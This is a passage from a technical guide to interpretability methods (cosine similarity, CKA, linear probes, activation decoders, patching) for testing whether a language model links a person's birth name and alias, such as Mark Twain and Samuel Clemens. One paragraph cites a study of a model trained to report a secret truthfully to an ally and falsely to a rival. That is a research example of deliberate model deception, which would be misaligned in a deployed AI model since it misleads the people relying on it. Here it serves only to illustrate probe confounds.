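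Two aliases from one batch may therefore have similar activations because the model learned them at the same time, even if they refer to different people. An invented alias may also have different activations from "Cleopatra" because the model learned it more recently. Both problems shrink if researchers compare the alias with the original names of its bearer and a matched stranger, and put both people's invented names in the same batch. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger also found that their probe's accuracy fell to 50% when they mixed all the data from the start, so shuffled training prevents the signal from forming.

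## Measuring how similar the two names' activations are

The most direct way to compare "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" inside a model is to take one activation for each name from the same layer and measure how similar the two vectors are. This requires no extra training and doesn't change the model's computation. But the usual measure is misleading in its raw form, because activations from the same layer have a lot in common regardless of which words they come from.

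### Cosine similarity and the shared mean

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and the activations for the two names were (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The dot product is 100 and each vector has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. But the activations for every other word at that layer may also have 10 as their first number. If the average activation is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0, because the two names had in common only the part that all words share.

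Real activations are lopsided in the same way. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an average activation for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the mean of those averages. The length of this overall mean grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token's typical distance from the mean is about 0.8 of that length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 at the last layer. Even if the tokens' deviations from the mean were unrelated, these ratios would give any two tokens a raw cosine of about 0.61 in the middle of the network and 0.92 at the end. A raw cosine for Twain and Clemens that rises towards the last layer may therefore reflect only the mean's growing relative size.

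Raw cosines are also hard to compare between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that anisotropy (the tendency of activations to point in the same direction) ranges from 0.491 in a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma-3 1B across twelve small models. A cosine of 0.85 could therefore be unusually high in one model and ordinary in another.

The mean has to come from a large set of names, read at the same layer and in the same sentences. Subtracting the mean of only the two vectors above would leave (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1, and any two different vectors would give that same cosine. Subtracting an average over all kinds of names removes what names have in common, while subtracting an average over nineteenth-century American writers also removes most of what Twain shares with them.

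Centring activations by subtracting their mean doesn't always improve a comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests how well distances between a model's activations for 169 demographic groups match survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. It therefore makes sense to report both the raw and the centred figures.

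### Which token, which sentences, which layers

A name's activation can be read from its last token, which is the natural choice because the model gathers facts about the entity there, or averaged over all its tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, compared the two methods in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They trained a prompt vector that makes the model write out a name given only an activation from that name. Using the last token, the model reproduced about 65% of names exactly, against 9% of random three-token sequences. Averaging improved the reproduction of names. But when they trained a linear map from landmarks to their countries, which reached 74% accuracy, averaging made the results worse. The average evidently holds more of the name's wording and less information about the entity, so the last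 token is the better choice for studying recall.

Averaging also favours long names. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's activation as the shared mean plus random noise. The noise cancels as more tokens enter the average, and the mean does not. For two unrelated names of m and n tokens, the expected raw cosine is approximately

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

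where ρ compares the strength of the noise with that of the mean. With ρ = 1, two unrelated names of two tokens each score 0.67, and two of four tokens each score 0.80. In four models trained on computer code, differences in length alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages appeared to be to Python. "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" probably takes more tokens than "Stevie Wonder", so an average over tokens would build this error into many pairs of birth and stage names.

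The name shouldn't open the prompt either, because the first position has a huge activation that has little to do with the word there. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that activation averages that included the first token had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, even random ones.

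The activation at a name's last token also reflects the rest of the sentence, so researchers average it over several sentences. The words before the name should be the same for both names and give no hint of who the person is. "Yesterday they were talking about Samuel Clemens" is suitable, but "The author of *Huckleberry Finn*, Samuel Clemens" is not. Sakata and colleagues dropped entities with fewer than five mentions because an average over so few is unreliable. Five is a sensible minimum, and ready-made templates make it easy to use twenty or more. Both names need the same number of sentences because Mitra and Kumar's argument also applies here, and the average for the name with more sentences would be closer to the mean. To check that there are enough sentences, a researcher can split them into halves and compare the average activation for "Mark Twain" between the two.

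Researchers should measure similarity at every layer and plot it as a curve. Reporting only the best layer inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even when there is no real similarity, and this effect grows with the number of layers searched. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this inflation for comparisons between models. A researcher who picks the best of 32 layers for Twain and Clemens must also pick the best of 32 for each control pair.

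### Comparing with matched strangers instead of zero

Even after centring, zero is the wrong standard. In Sakata and colleagues' data, the nearest neighbour of Tesla, Inc. was Nissan, another carmaker. The useful quantity is therefore the advantage of the true pairs over the crossed ones:

½ [cos(Twain, Clemens) + cos(O. Henry, Porter)] − ½ [cos(Twain, Porter) + cos(O. Henry, Clemens)]

In an invented example, the true pairs score 0.62 and 0.58, and the crossed pairs score 0.55 and 0.53. The true pairs' average of 0.60 looks high by itself but is only 0.06 above the crossed pairs' average. Whether that difference is more than luck depends on the other pairs in the study. Following Gröger and colleagues, a researcher can shuffle which alias goes with which main name a thousand times and count how often the shuffled pairs score at least as high as the true ones. Aliases should be shuffled only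 within groups of matched strangers, since otherwise the true pairs could score higher just because the model distinguishes novelists from footballers.

Cárdenas Piepereit's results show how much association alone can contribute to similarity. In Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, 12 pairs of words on related topics had activations closer than chance at all five layers tested. Twelve pairs of near-synonyms with dissimilar spellings were reliably closer than chance at every layer only in Mistral-7B. In the other three models, they were no closer than chance at middle layers. A test with 12 pairs could easily miss a real effect, but the results suggest that words that occur together may have more similar activations than words that mean the same thing.

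*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), which compares facts across languages, is a good model for choosing controls. It compares the similarity of one fact in two languages with the similarity of different facts about the same relation, and of facts about different relations. For names, the equivalent would be to compare Twain with Clemens, with the alias of a matched but unrelated person, and with the alias of someone from a different profession.

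### CKA and the problem of rotated codes

Cosine similarity compares one pair at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, takes two whole sets of activations. Let X be a table with one row for each of n people, holding the activation for that person's main name, and let Y hold the activations for their aliases in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

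CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. The same number results from listing how similar each person is to every other person under the main names (the matrix XXᵀ), listing the same for the aliases (YYᵀ), and measuring how well the two lists agree. CKA is high if the people who resemble Twain under their pen names also resemble Clemens under their birth names.

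CKA can be high even when the activations for "Twain" and "Clemens" are not alike. If one rotation U turns every main-name activation into the corresponding alias activation, so that Y = XU, then YYᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and CKA is exactly 1. In the example below, each activation has two numbers, and each birth name's activation is the pen name's activation rotated by a quarter turn.

| Person | Pen name | Birth name |
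|---|---|---|
| Mark Twain / Samuel Clemens | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| O. Henry / William Sidney Porter | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| George Eliot / Mary Ann Evans | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Lewis Carroll / Charles Dodgson | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

CKA is 1, but the cosine between each writer's two names is 0. The activation for "Samuel Clemens" is identical to the one for "O. Henry". If later layers read facts from pen names in these coordinates, copying the Clemens activation into a prompt about Twain would make the model answer "Greensboro" instead of "Hannibal".

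If two names share an entity code, both must produce it in the same coordinates, because the weights that read it are fixed and respond to particular directions. CKA detects only whether the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, possibly in different coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to ignore rotation because two networks trained from different random starting points have no reason to use matching coordinates. Two names in one model do share coordinates, and CKA discards that information. Separate codes can also have the same arrangement. If a model learned similar facts about the four writers under each set of names, Twain might be near O. Henry in both sets without any connection between the sets.

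High scores can also result from using too few names. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA of unrelated data rises with the ratio of dimensions to examples. For two sets of n random vectors with d dimensions, CKA is roughly d / (n + d), so 200 names with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.95. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but researchers still have to measure it by shuffling the aliases.

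CKA is most useful alongside cosine similarity. It subtracts the column means from X and Y separately, which removes any constant difference between the two sets, such as a signal for rare names that all the aliases share. If CKA is high but cosine is low, a researcher can also subtract the separate means before computing cosines. If the cosines then rise, the two sets probably differ by a constant shift, and if they stay low, the difference is probably a rotation or some other change of coordinates.

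### How well models group the names of one entity

Sakata and colleagues carried out the largest test of whether activations group names by entity. They used 164,516 sentences containing 24,289 different names for 7,877 entities, and five models: GPT-2, Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each entity they averaged the activations of all its mentions to find a centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre.

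Purity is the share of mentions in a cluster that belong to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that are in its own cluster. Suppose Twain has ten mentions, six as "Mark Twain" and four as "Samuel Clemens". If his cluster contains only the six "Mark Twain" mentions, purity is 1 but inverse purity is 0.6. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.75.

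To see how spelling affected the scores, Sakata and colleagues sorted entities by how many letters must change to turn one name into another, relative to the names' length. The F1 scores below are averages over the whole range, from near-identical names to completely different ones.

| Model | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.38 | 0.66 (layer 6 of 12) | 0.65 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.29 | 0.82 (layer 7 of 32) | 0.64 |
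| Llama-2 13B | 0.29 | 0.84 (layer 6 of 40) | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.44 | 0.83 (layer 5 of 32) | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.83 (layers 4 and 6 of 32) | 0.66 |

The four larger models' scores peak within the first quarter of their layers and then decline, perhaps because the later layers are used to predict the next word. FastText, an older system that gives a name the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.61. GPT-2 scored barely higher, and the larger models scored about 0.2 higher. In all five models, scores dropped once the two names differed in more than about 80% of their letters, as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés do.

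The number of dimensions strongly affects the measure. With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.99, higher than Llama-2 7B's 0.93. With 20 dimensions, they scored 0.01 and the model 0.91. Random vectors score high in many dimensions because each mention helps determine its own entity's centre. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a mention is noticeably close only to the centre it contributed to. An entity can therefore score perfectly even if its two names have perpendicular activations, since its centre lies halfway between them and is still closer to both than any other centre is.

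Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced all activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. This makes random vectors unlikely to score well, but the method uses the entity labels to find those directions. The results show that a small part of the activation can be used to group names by entity. They don't show that whole activations group names this way, or that the model uses those 20 dimensions.

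Two further tests looked for a connection between the activations and the model's answers. Llama-2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations whose name variants were spelled alike and 20 whose variants differed widely. On average, 71% of the answers for an organisation agreed in the first group and 39% in the second. Some disagreements were small. For example, the model answered 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross". Unusual variants are presumably also rarer in the training text, which could lower agreement regardless of how similar the activations are.

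In the other test, they placed an entity's activation in a question that asked Llama-2 13B to choose between the right entity and its nearest neighbour. With activations from early layers, the model answered correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. But accuracy correlated only weakly (about 0.18) with how well an entity's mentions clustered, so even a good clustering score is a poor guide to what the model can do with a particular name.

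### Similar activations with different effects

Later layers don't respond equally to every part of an activation. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but a layer that reads only the second number receives 1 from the first vector and 0 from the second. Conversely, (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 1) have a cosine of 0.04, but a layer that reads only the third number receives 1 from both. A shared entity code could likewise be a small part of two otherwise different activations.

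Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse changes the activations between the layers but leaves every output the same. In one example, they chose weights that arranged these activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Similar activations can also produce different outputs if the second layer's weights differ. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends part of the result to nonlinear networks, which can also compute the same function without having aligned activations. However, Braun and colleagues show that similarity isn't arbitrary when networks' outputs are robust to small random changes in their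 weights, because such networks must use activations that reflect the task.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (August 2026) studied the reverse of the two-name problem, one word with two meanings, such as "bank" or "mouse". For each word, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between its activations in two sentences. These are the averages for words with unrelated meanings.

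| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two names' activations moved apart until the middle layers and then partly converged again, but the next-word predictions read from them kept diverging. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between the predictions (0 if they are identical) rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 and then 16.5. When Scott and colleagues copied the late-layer activation from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the activation came from. The differences that remained in the late layers were therefore enough to determine the output.

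Parts of this result are less secure. Scott and colleagues did not subtract the mean. They argue that this can't explain the pattern because earlier work found activations most tightly bunched in the middle layers, but the GPT-2 figures in *Attention Mean Fields* show the tightest bunching at the last layer. Some of the late convergence in GPT-2 may therefore be an effect of the mean. Some of their sentences also give the clue too late. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so any differences in the activations at "bank" must come from the words before it. Neither problem affects the basic finding that activations with a high cosine (about 0.83 in GPT-2's late layers) can lead to very different predictions.

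Cárdenas Piepereit found a similar gap when mapping activations between models. A trained map from Phi-3-mini's activations to Mistral-7B's identified the correct question out of 20 in 45% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting the mapped activations into Mistral-7B during text generation did not steer the output towards the correct question in any of 30 attempts.

### What a similarity result can rule out

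Similarity is least able to rule out the possibility that a model stores a separate copy of the facts under each name. If a model learned about Hannibal, the steamboats and *Huckleberry Finn* once under each name, it would add much the same facts to the activation at "Twain" as at "Clemens". By the middle layers, the two activations could be closer to each other than to the activation for any matched but unrelated person, even if the model had no link between the two copies.

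| Result | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs no closer than crossed pairs at any layer, although one name in different sentences scores high | A shared code that makes up much of the activation | A small shared code, a link used only at the final token, separate copies |
| True pairs closer as soon as the model has read the whole name | A link retrieved in later layers as the only source of the similarity | A shared code, separate copies with the same facts |
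| True pairs closer only from the middle layers on | A large shared code from the start | A link, slow recognition of the alias, separate copies with the same facts |
| CKA above its shuffled baseline, but cosines no higher than for crossed pairs, even with separate means | A large shared code in the same coordinates | A small shared code, separate copies arranged alike |

The layer where the two names' activations first become more similar than those of matched strangers is more informative than the size of the difference. If this happens before the model has added any facts about Twain to the activation, those facts can't be what makes the names similar, and separate copies become a less likely explanation. Geva and colleagues' method of translating activations into vocabulary words can estimate where the model adds the facts, but it is least reliable in early layers, where the two explanations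 differ most.

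## Testing whether a probe trained on one name reads the other

A linear probe can find a shared code that cosine similarity misses because the code is only a small part of the activation. The probe is a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation. A probe for whether someone was born before 1850 would compute

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and answer "yes" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed. For a question with ten possible answers, the probe learns ten sets of weights and picks the answer with the highest score.

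If a probe trained on main names such as "Mark Twain" also gives the right answers for aliases without retraining, the information must lie in much the same directions for both kinds of name, as a shared code requires. In the example of the four writers with rotated activations, a probe trained on the pen names would identify Samuel Clemens as O. Henry, although CKA was 1.

### Attribute probes and person probes

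An attribute probe predicts a property that many people share, such as their decade of birth. A researcher trains it on the main names of one group of people and tests it on the aliases of another, so it must classify "Samuel Clemens" without having seen "Mark Twain". If it gives the right decade, the alias's activation contains that information in the same form as the activations for other people's main names. But a model that stores separate copies of the facts about Twain under each name could also produce this result. It could represent the 1830s the same way in both copies, as it presumably does for two unrelated people born in the same year.

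A person probe is trained to identify individuals. It might be trained on twenty sentences about each of fifty people under their main names, then tested on whether it assigns sentences about "Samuel Clemens" to Twain. To do so, it needs information that distinguishes Twain from the other 49 people, which a birth decade can't do. That information may be a single representation of Twain that both names activate, or a combination of facts about him that the model stores separately under each name. Unlike an attribute probe, a person probe doesn't show that any particular fact is available under the alias.

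A probe for decade may transfer from "Twain" to "Clemens" when a probe for identity does not. In that case, the activation for "Clemens" contains information about the right period but not whatever the identity probe used to identify Twain.

### The transfer ratio

A probe's accuracy on aliases means little without its accuracy on main names. The transfer ratio compares the two after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

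transfer ratio = (transfer accuracy − chance) / (within-name accuracy − chance)

Within-name accuracy is the probe's accuracy on main names in held-out data, meaning new people for an attribute probe and new sentences for a person probe. Suppose a probe chooses between ten equally common birth decades, so chance is 10%. It gets 60% right for the main names of new people and 40% right for the same people's aliases. The ratio of alias accuracy to main-name accuracy, after subtracting chance from each, is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.6, so 60% of the probe's advantage over guessing carries over to aliases. The ratio is 1 when the two accuracies are equal and 0 when alias accuracy is at chance.

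The missing 40% has two possible causes, and a second probe, trained and tested on aliases, can distinguish them. If that probe also reaches only 40% accuracy, the aliases' activations contain less readable information about birth decades. If it reaches 60%, they contain the information in a different form. The ratio is also unreliable when within-name accuracy is close to chance. Scores of 13% within names and 12% across names give a ratio of 0.67, but a few different guesses could change it greatly, so researchers should report the accuracies as well.

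For a person probe with fifty people, nominal chance accuracy is 2%, but the probe can beat that just by detecting that a sentence is about a nineteenth-century American writer. Comparing the correct person with a matched stranger gives a fairer baseline. For sentences about "Samuel Clemens", the researcher compares only the probe's scores for Twain and O. Henry. A probe that relies on what the two men have in common will score Twain higher about half the time.

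### The layer where transfer begins

Researchers train a separate probe at each layer and look for the earliest layer from which every probe works on aliases. The person probe's success on main names doesn't show at which layer a model identifies someone. The token "Twain" already differs from "Henry" at the input, so the probe can score almost perfectly before the model has processed anything.

Attribute probes improve more gradually across layers. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained probes to predict historical figures' years of death, using the activation at the last token of each name. In Llama-2-7B, the probe explained 31% of the variation at the input and 78% at layer 24 of 32.

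Suppose a person probe begins to recognise aliases at layer 12, while an attribute probe already works on main names at layer 5. A linking fact would produce this delay, because Twain's code appears only after the model has recalled the link. Slow recognition of a rare alias would also delay transfer. An attribute probe trained on aliases can help distinguish these explanations. If it works on other people's aliases at layer 6, the model has some information about those people well before Twain's code appears, which fits a link better than slow recognition. This result would not rule out separate copies of the same facts.

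The closest published experiment uses descriptions instead of aliases. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects, each followed by "This object is called". It then used a similarity measure, not a trained probe, to compare the activation at "called" with the activations for eleven candidate names, only one of them correct. The ten wrong names were similar in length to the right one and about as familiar to the model. Each object scored 1 if the right name ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on, so guessing would average 0.27. At their best layers, the models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91.

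This similarity test and a patching test both succeeded only from layer 11 onward, in models with 24 or 32 layers. But Cárdenas Piepereit switched to a stronger kind of patch at 40% of the network's depth and warns that this partly explains the apparent starting point. The layer where transfer begins also depends on the test's sensitivity, so main names and aliases need the same test and the same number of examples.

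### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

Much of an attribute probe's success may not require a language model. Barenholtz repeated the year-of-death test with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name explained 42 to 57% of the variation. Llama-2 did better mostly by placing people in the right century. Within a century, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true dates, and its median error was 95 years.

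Birth decade is therefore a poor attribute for a group of nineteenth-century writers, and in a group that spans many centuries the probe may succeed by recognising old-fashioned names. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear method could predict from the century. This removed less than 4% of their variance but almost all of the probe's accuracy, which shows that a probe may depend on a very small part of the activation. A sensible baseline is to train the same probe on static vectors of the main names and test it on static vectors of the aliases, since only transfer beyond that baseline is evidence about the language model.

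Using facts that nobody could guess from a name would avoid the problem, but probes predict such facts poorly. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, invented 200 people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on their biographies. They trained a probe on activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy ranged from 18 to 38% across six attributes, each with at most ten possible answers. Attribute probes seem to work best on properties that word associations can predict, which limits what we can learn from them about aliases.

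Spelling can also help a probe. In the corpus that Gopal and colleagues used, most true pairs are a longer and a shorter version of one name, and a minority are aliases with little in common. They also applied a probe trained on Latin-script names to Devanagari, which removes the shared letters but still tests two spellings of one name.

Another error is to include the same person in both the training and test data of an attribute probe. A probe trained to link "Mark Twain" with the 1830s could give the right answer for "Samuel Clemens" by identifying the person, without decoding a birth decade. All of a person's names and sentences must therefore go on the same side of the split. A person probe needs the same people on both sides, so the researcher should split the data by sentence instead, and choose the layer and other settings using people who are not in the final test.

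Given 200 names and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even birth decades assigned at random. It will then do well on new sentences that contain the same names, because it has memorised each name's label. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed running control tasks with such random labels and comparing the accuracy with that on the real labels, to separate what the activations contain from what the probe can memorise.

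Testing an attribute probe on new people largely prevents it from succeeding by memorising names, because nothing predicts a stranger's random label. A person probe memorises names in training, so its high accuracy on main names is unremarkable and only the aliases test it. The appropriate control shuffles the aliases among matched strangers, as for similarity scores.

### Probes that fail although the information is there

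A probe may learn a feature that matches the right answer only in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a Gemma-2-9B model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With the ally, the true bit and the model's answer were always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could learn either. On cases with the rival, this probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations.

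With names, fame might be a confounder. If the earlier writers in the training data are also more famous, a probe for birth decade may partly learn fame and then predict the wrong decade for aliases, most of which are rare. Training on a mixture of main names and aliases can show that the information is present, but not that both kinds of name encode it the same way. If main names encoded the decade in the activation's first number and aliases in the second, a probe that added the two numbers would work on both. Testing for a shared direction requires training on one kind of name and testing on the other.

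In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stores the same kind of information in two different directions. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character implying one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. At each full stop, a probe had to identify the trait of every character described so far. A single linear classifier was right 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. They then gave the probe several classifiers and a component that learned which one to use for each character at each full stop. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two classifiers and 56.3% with four.

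One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. Their weights had a correlation of 0.11, so "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" lie in largely unrelated directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared which traits had similar directions in each classifier. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.34, so the second set of directions wasn't simply a rotated copy of the first. A probe trained only on current characters would miss much of what the model represents about previous ones.

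In further tests, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the model doesn't use the two representations of a trait equally. When the model was asked to name the tall character in a list, swapping the activations at that character's own words changed its answer. Swapping the copy of the trait at the next character's words had no effect, although a probe could read the trait there. That copy did affect its answers to questions about order, such as who came after Alice.

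In this study every character has one name and the prompt supplies the traits, so it bears on aliases only by analogy. Still, it suggests that if a probe trained on names like "Twain" fails on aliases like "Clemens", but a probe trained on the aliases succeeds, the model encodes the information under both names in different directions. That result would count against a shared code at that layer, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the information the second probe found.

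### Reading the entity out in words

A probe can only choose among the answers in its training data. *Patchscopes* avoids this limit by having the model generate a description of the activation. A researcher runs the model on a sentence ending in "Samuel Clemens" and saves the activation at the last token of the name. The model then processes a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", with the saved activation in place of the one at "X", and continues the text. When the activation is taken from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the description changes from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

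The second prompt doesn't mention Clemens, so if the model outputs "Mark Twain", the name must come from the saved activation or from what later layers add to it. This ambiguity is serious because an activation that contains only "Samuel Clemens" could still produce "Mark Twain" if the model retrieves the link between the two names while processing the second prompt.

Li and colleagues show that decoders add facts from their own training. They trained a decoder on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts. A decoder that relied only on facts in the activations should have failed, but this one answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. It had evidently recovered the name from the activation and added the facts itself.

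A decoder can also miss information that the activations contain. In the experiment with object descriptions, Cárdenas Piepereit tried a Patchscopes-style method on the same activations. Its best scores were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30, barely above the 0.27 expected from guessing, although the similarity test had identified the right names.

When Morand and colleagues had models reproduce names from activations, they counted another name for the same entity as an error. In their sample of errors from layer 15 of Phi-2, the model replaced the alias "Rangoon" with "Yangon", the city's current name, even though the training rewarded the alias. Most of the other errors in the sample confused different people with similar names or backgrounds, such as two Italian football managers. Frequent names were also much easier to reproduce than rare ones. A decoder might therefore write "Mark Twain" for "Samuel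 Clemens" partly because it is biased towards common names.

The other relevant example from Morand and colleagues is closer to what we would expect if the two names were linked. Given activations for the phrase "City of Lights", the decoder produced the phrase itself from early and middle layers and "Paris" only from late ones. They always inserted the activation at the model's input, and here they used the same trained prompt for every layer, so the difference must come from the activation rather than the decoder. But this is one example, and the phrase is as much a description as a name. Late layers also shift towards predicting the next word, which may be why "Paris" appears there.

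Several newer decoders are models trained to put activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about an activation, so a researcher could ask "Who is this person?". In one test, they gave these oracles activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by the name of an invented person whose biography the target model had learned. The oracles identified attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the oracles missed much of the information the target models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess when uncertain.

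Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which consist of two models trained together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can contain information that the text doesn't state outright. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying attributes such as a writer's native language from these descriptions than from the text.

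The descriptions may still be too vague to separate two similar people. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares the rebuilt activation only with the original, not with rival candidates. "A nineteenth-century American humorist" could therefore score well without identifying Twain. The method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) seems better suited to names, because it ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. A researcher could enter "Mark Twain", "Samuel Clemens" and "O. Henry" as candidates.

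| Output for "Samuel Clemens" | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "Samuel Clemens" at every layer | Separate copies, or a link used only at the final token | The decoder's training rewards repeating the name; the shared code is too small for it to detect |
| "Mark Twain" as soon as the model has read the whole name | A shared code | The decoder recalls the link itself or favours common names |
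| "Samuel Clemens" at first, "Mark Twain" in later layers | A link recalled at the name | Slow recognition of the alias; a late layer predicting the next word |
| "An American writer" | Shared traits without a specific identity | The decoder's training rewards general descriptions |

Running the same decoder on "William Sidney Porter" shows how often it writes "Mark Twain" for a different person. Only a higher rate for "Samuel Clemens" is evidence that the decoder has connected the two names, and even then it could have made the connection itself rather than read it from the activations.

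## Swapping activations between the names

A similarity score or a probe can show that the activations for "Twain" and "Clemens" have something in common, but not that the model uses what they share to recall facts. Activation patching, or swapping, tests this by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the answer.

### One swap from start to finish

Suppose a model completes "Yesterday they were talking about Mark Twain, who grew up in the town of" with "Hannibal", but prefers "Boston" when "Samuel Clemens" replaces "Mark Twain". The Twain sentence is the donor and the Clemens sentence is the recipient. A researcher runs the donor and saves the activation at the last token of "Twain" at layer 10. They then run the recipient twice, once unchanged and once with the saved activation replacing the one at the last token of "Clemens" at layer 10. In the patched run, the later layers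 use Twain's activation at that position, but the input text is still the Clemens sentence.

The margin in each run is the logit for "Hannibal" minus the logit for "Boston". If it is −4 in the recipient run, +5 in the donor run and +3.2 in the patched run, the recovery score is

R = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (3.2 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.8

so the swap transferred 80% of the difference. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the patched run favours "Hannibal" as strongly as the donor run. The answer also changes here, because the patched margin is positive. With these numbers that happens only once R exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. A swap with a score of 0.4 would move the margin a long way and leave the answer at "Boston", so researchers should report how many answers changed as well as the average score.

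The score is unreliable when the donor and recipient margins are close. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses the same score and keeps only pairs in which each run favours its own answer and the margins differ by at least 0.25. That minimum looks low for other models. Gopal and colleagues found that processing the same prompts in different batches could move a margin near the decision boundary by up to 1.5 through rounding alone. If the two margins were 0.5 apart, a rounding error of 0.4 would look like a score of 0.8. It is safer to require a gap of several points and to process all three runs in batches of the same shape.

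If the model answers "Hannibal" for both names, the gap is close to zero and the score is meaningless. The answer also stays the same under all three hypotheses, so a swap is informative only if it could change the answer.

### Swap designs and what each hypothesis predicts

A rescue uses a fact that the model recalls for Twain but not for Clemens, as in the example above. This is the most intuitive design, but replacing the whole activation should restore "Hannibal" under all three hypotheses, because from that layer on the model uses the activation for "Twain", whatever it has stored under "Clemens". A successful rescue shows that the problem lies in how the model has represented the alias by that layer, since the later layers can evidently produce the right answer in this sentence. If the rescue fails at every layer, the final token probably gets its information from somewhere else, such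 as the earlier tokens of the name. To learn which hypothesis is right, a researcher has to transfer only part of the vector or use one of the other designs.

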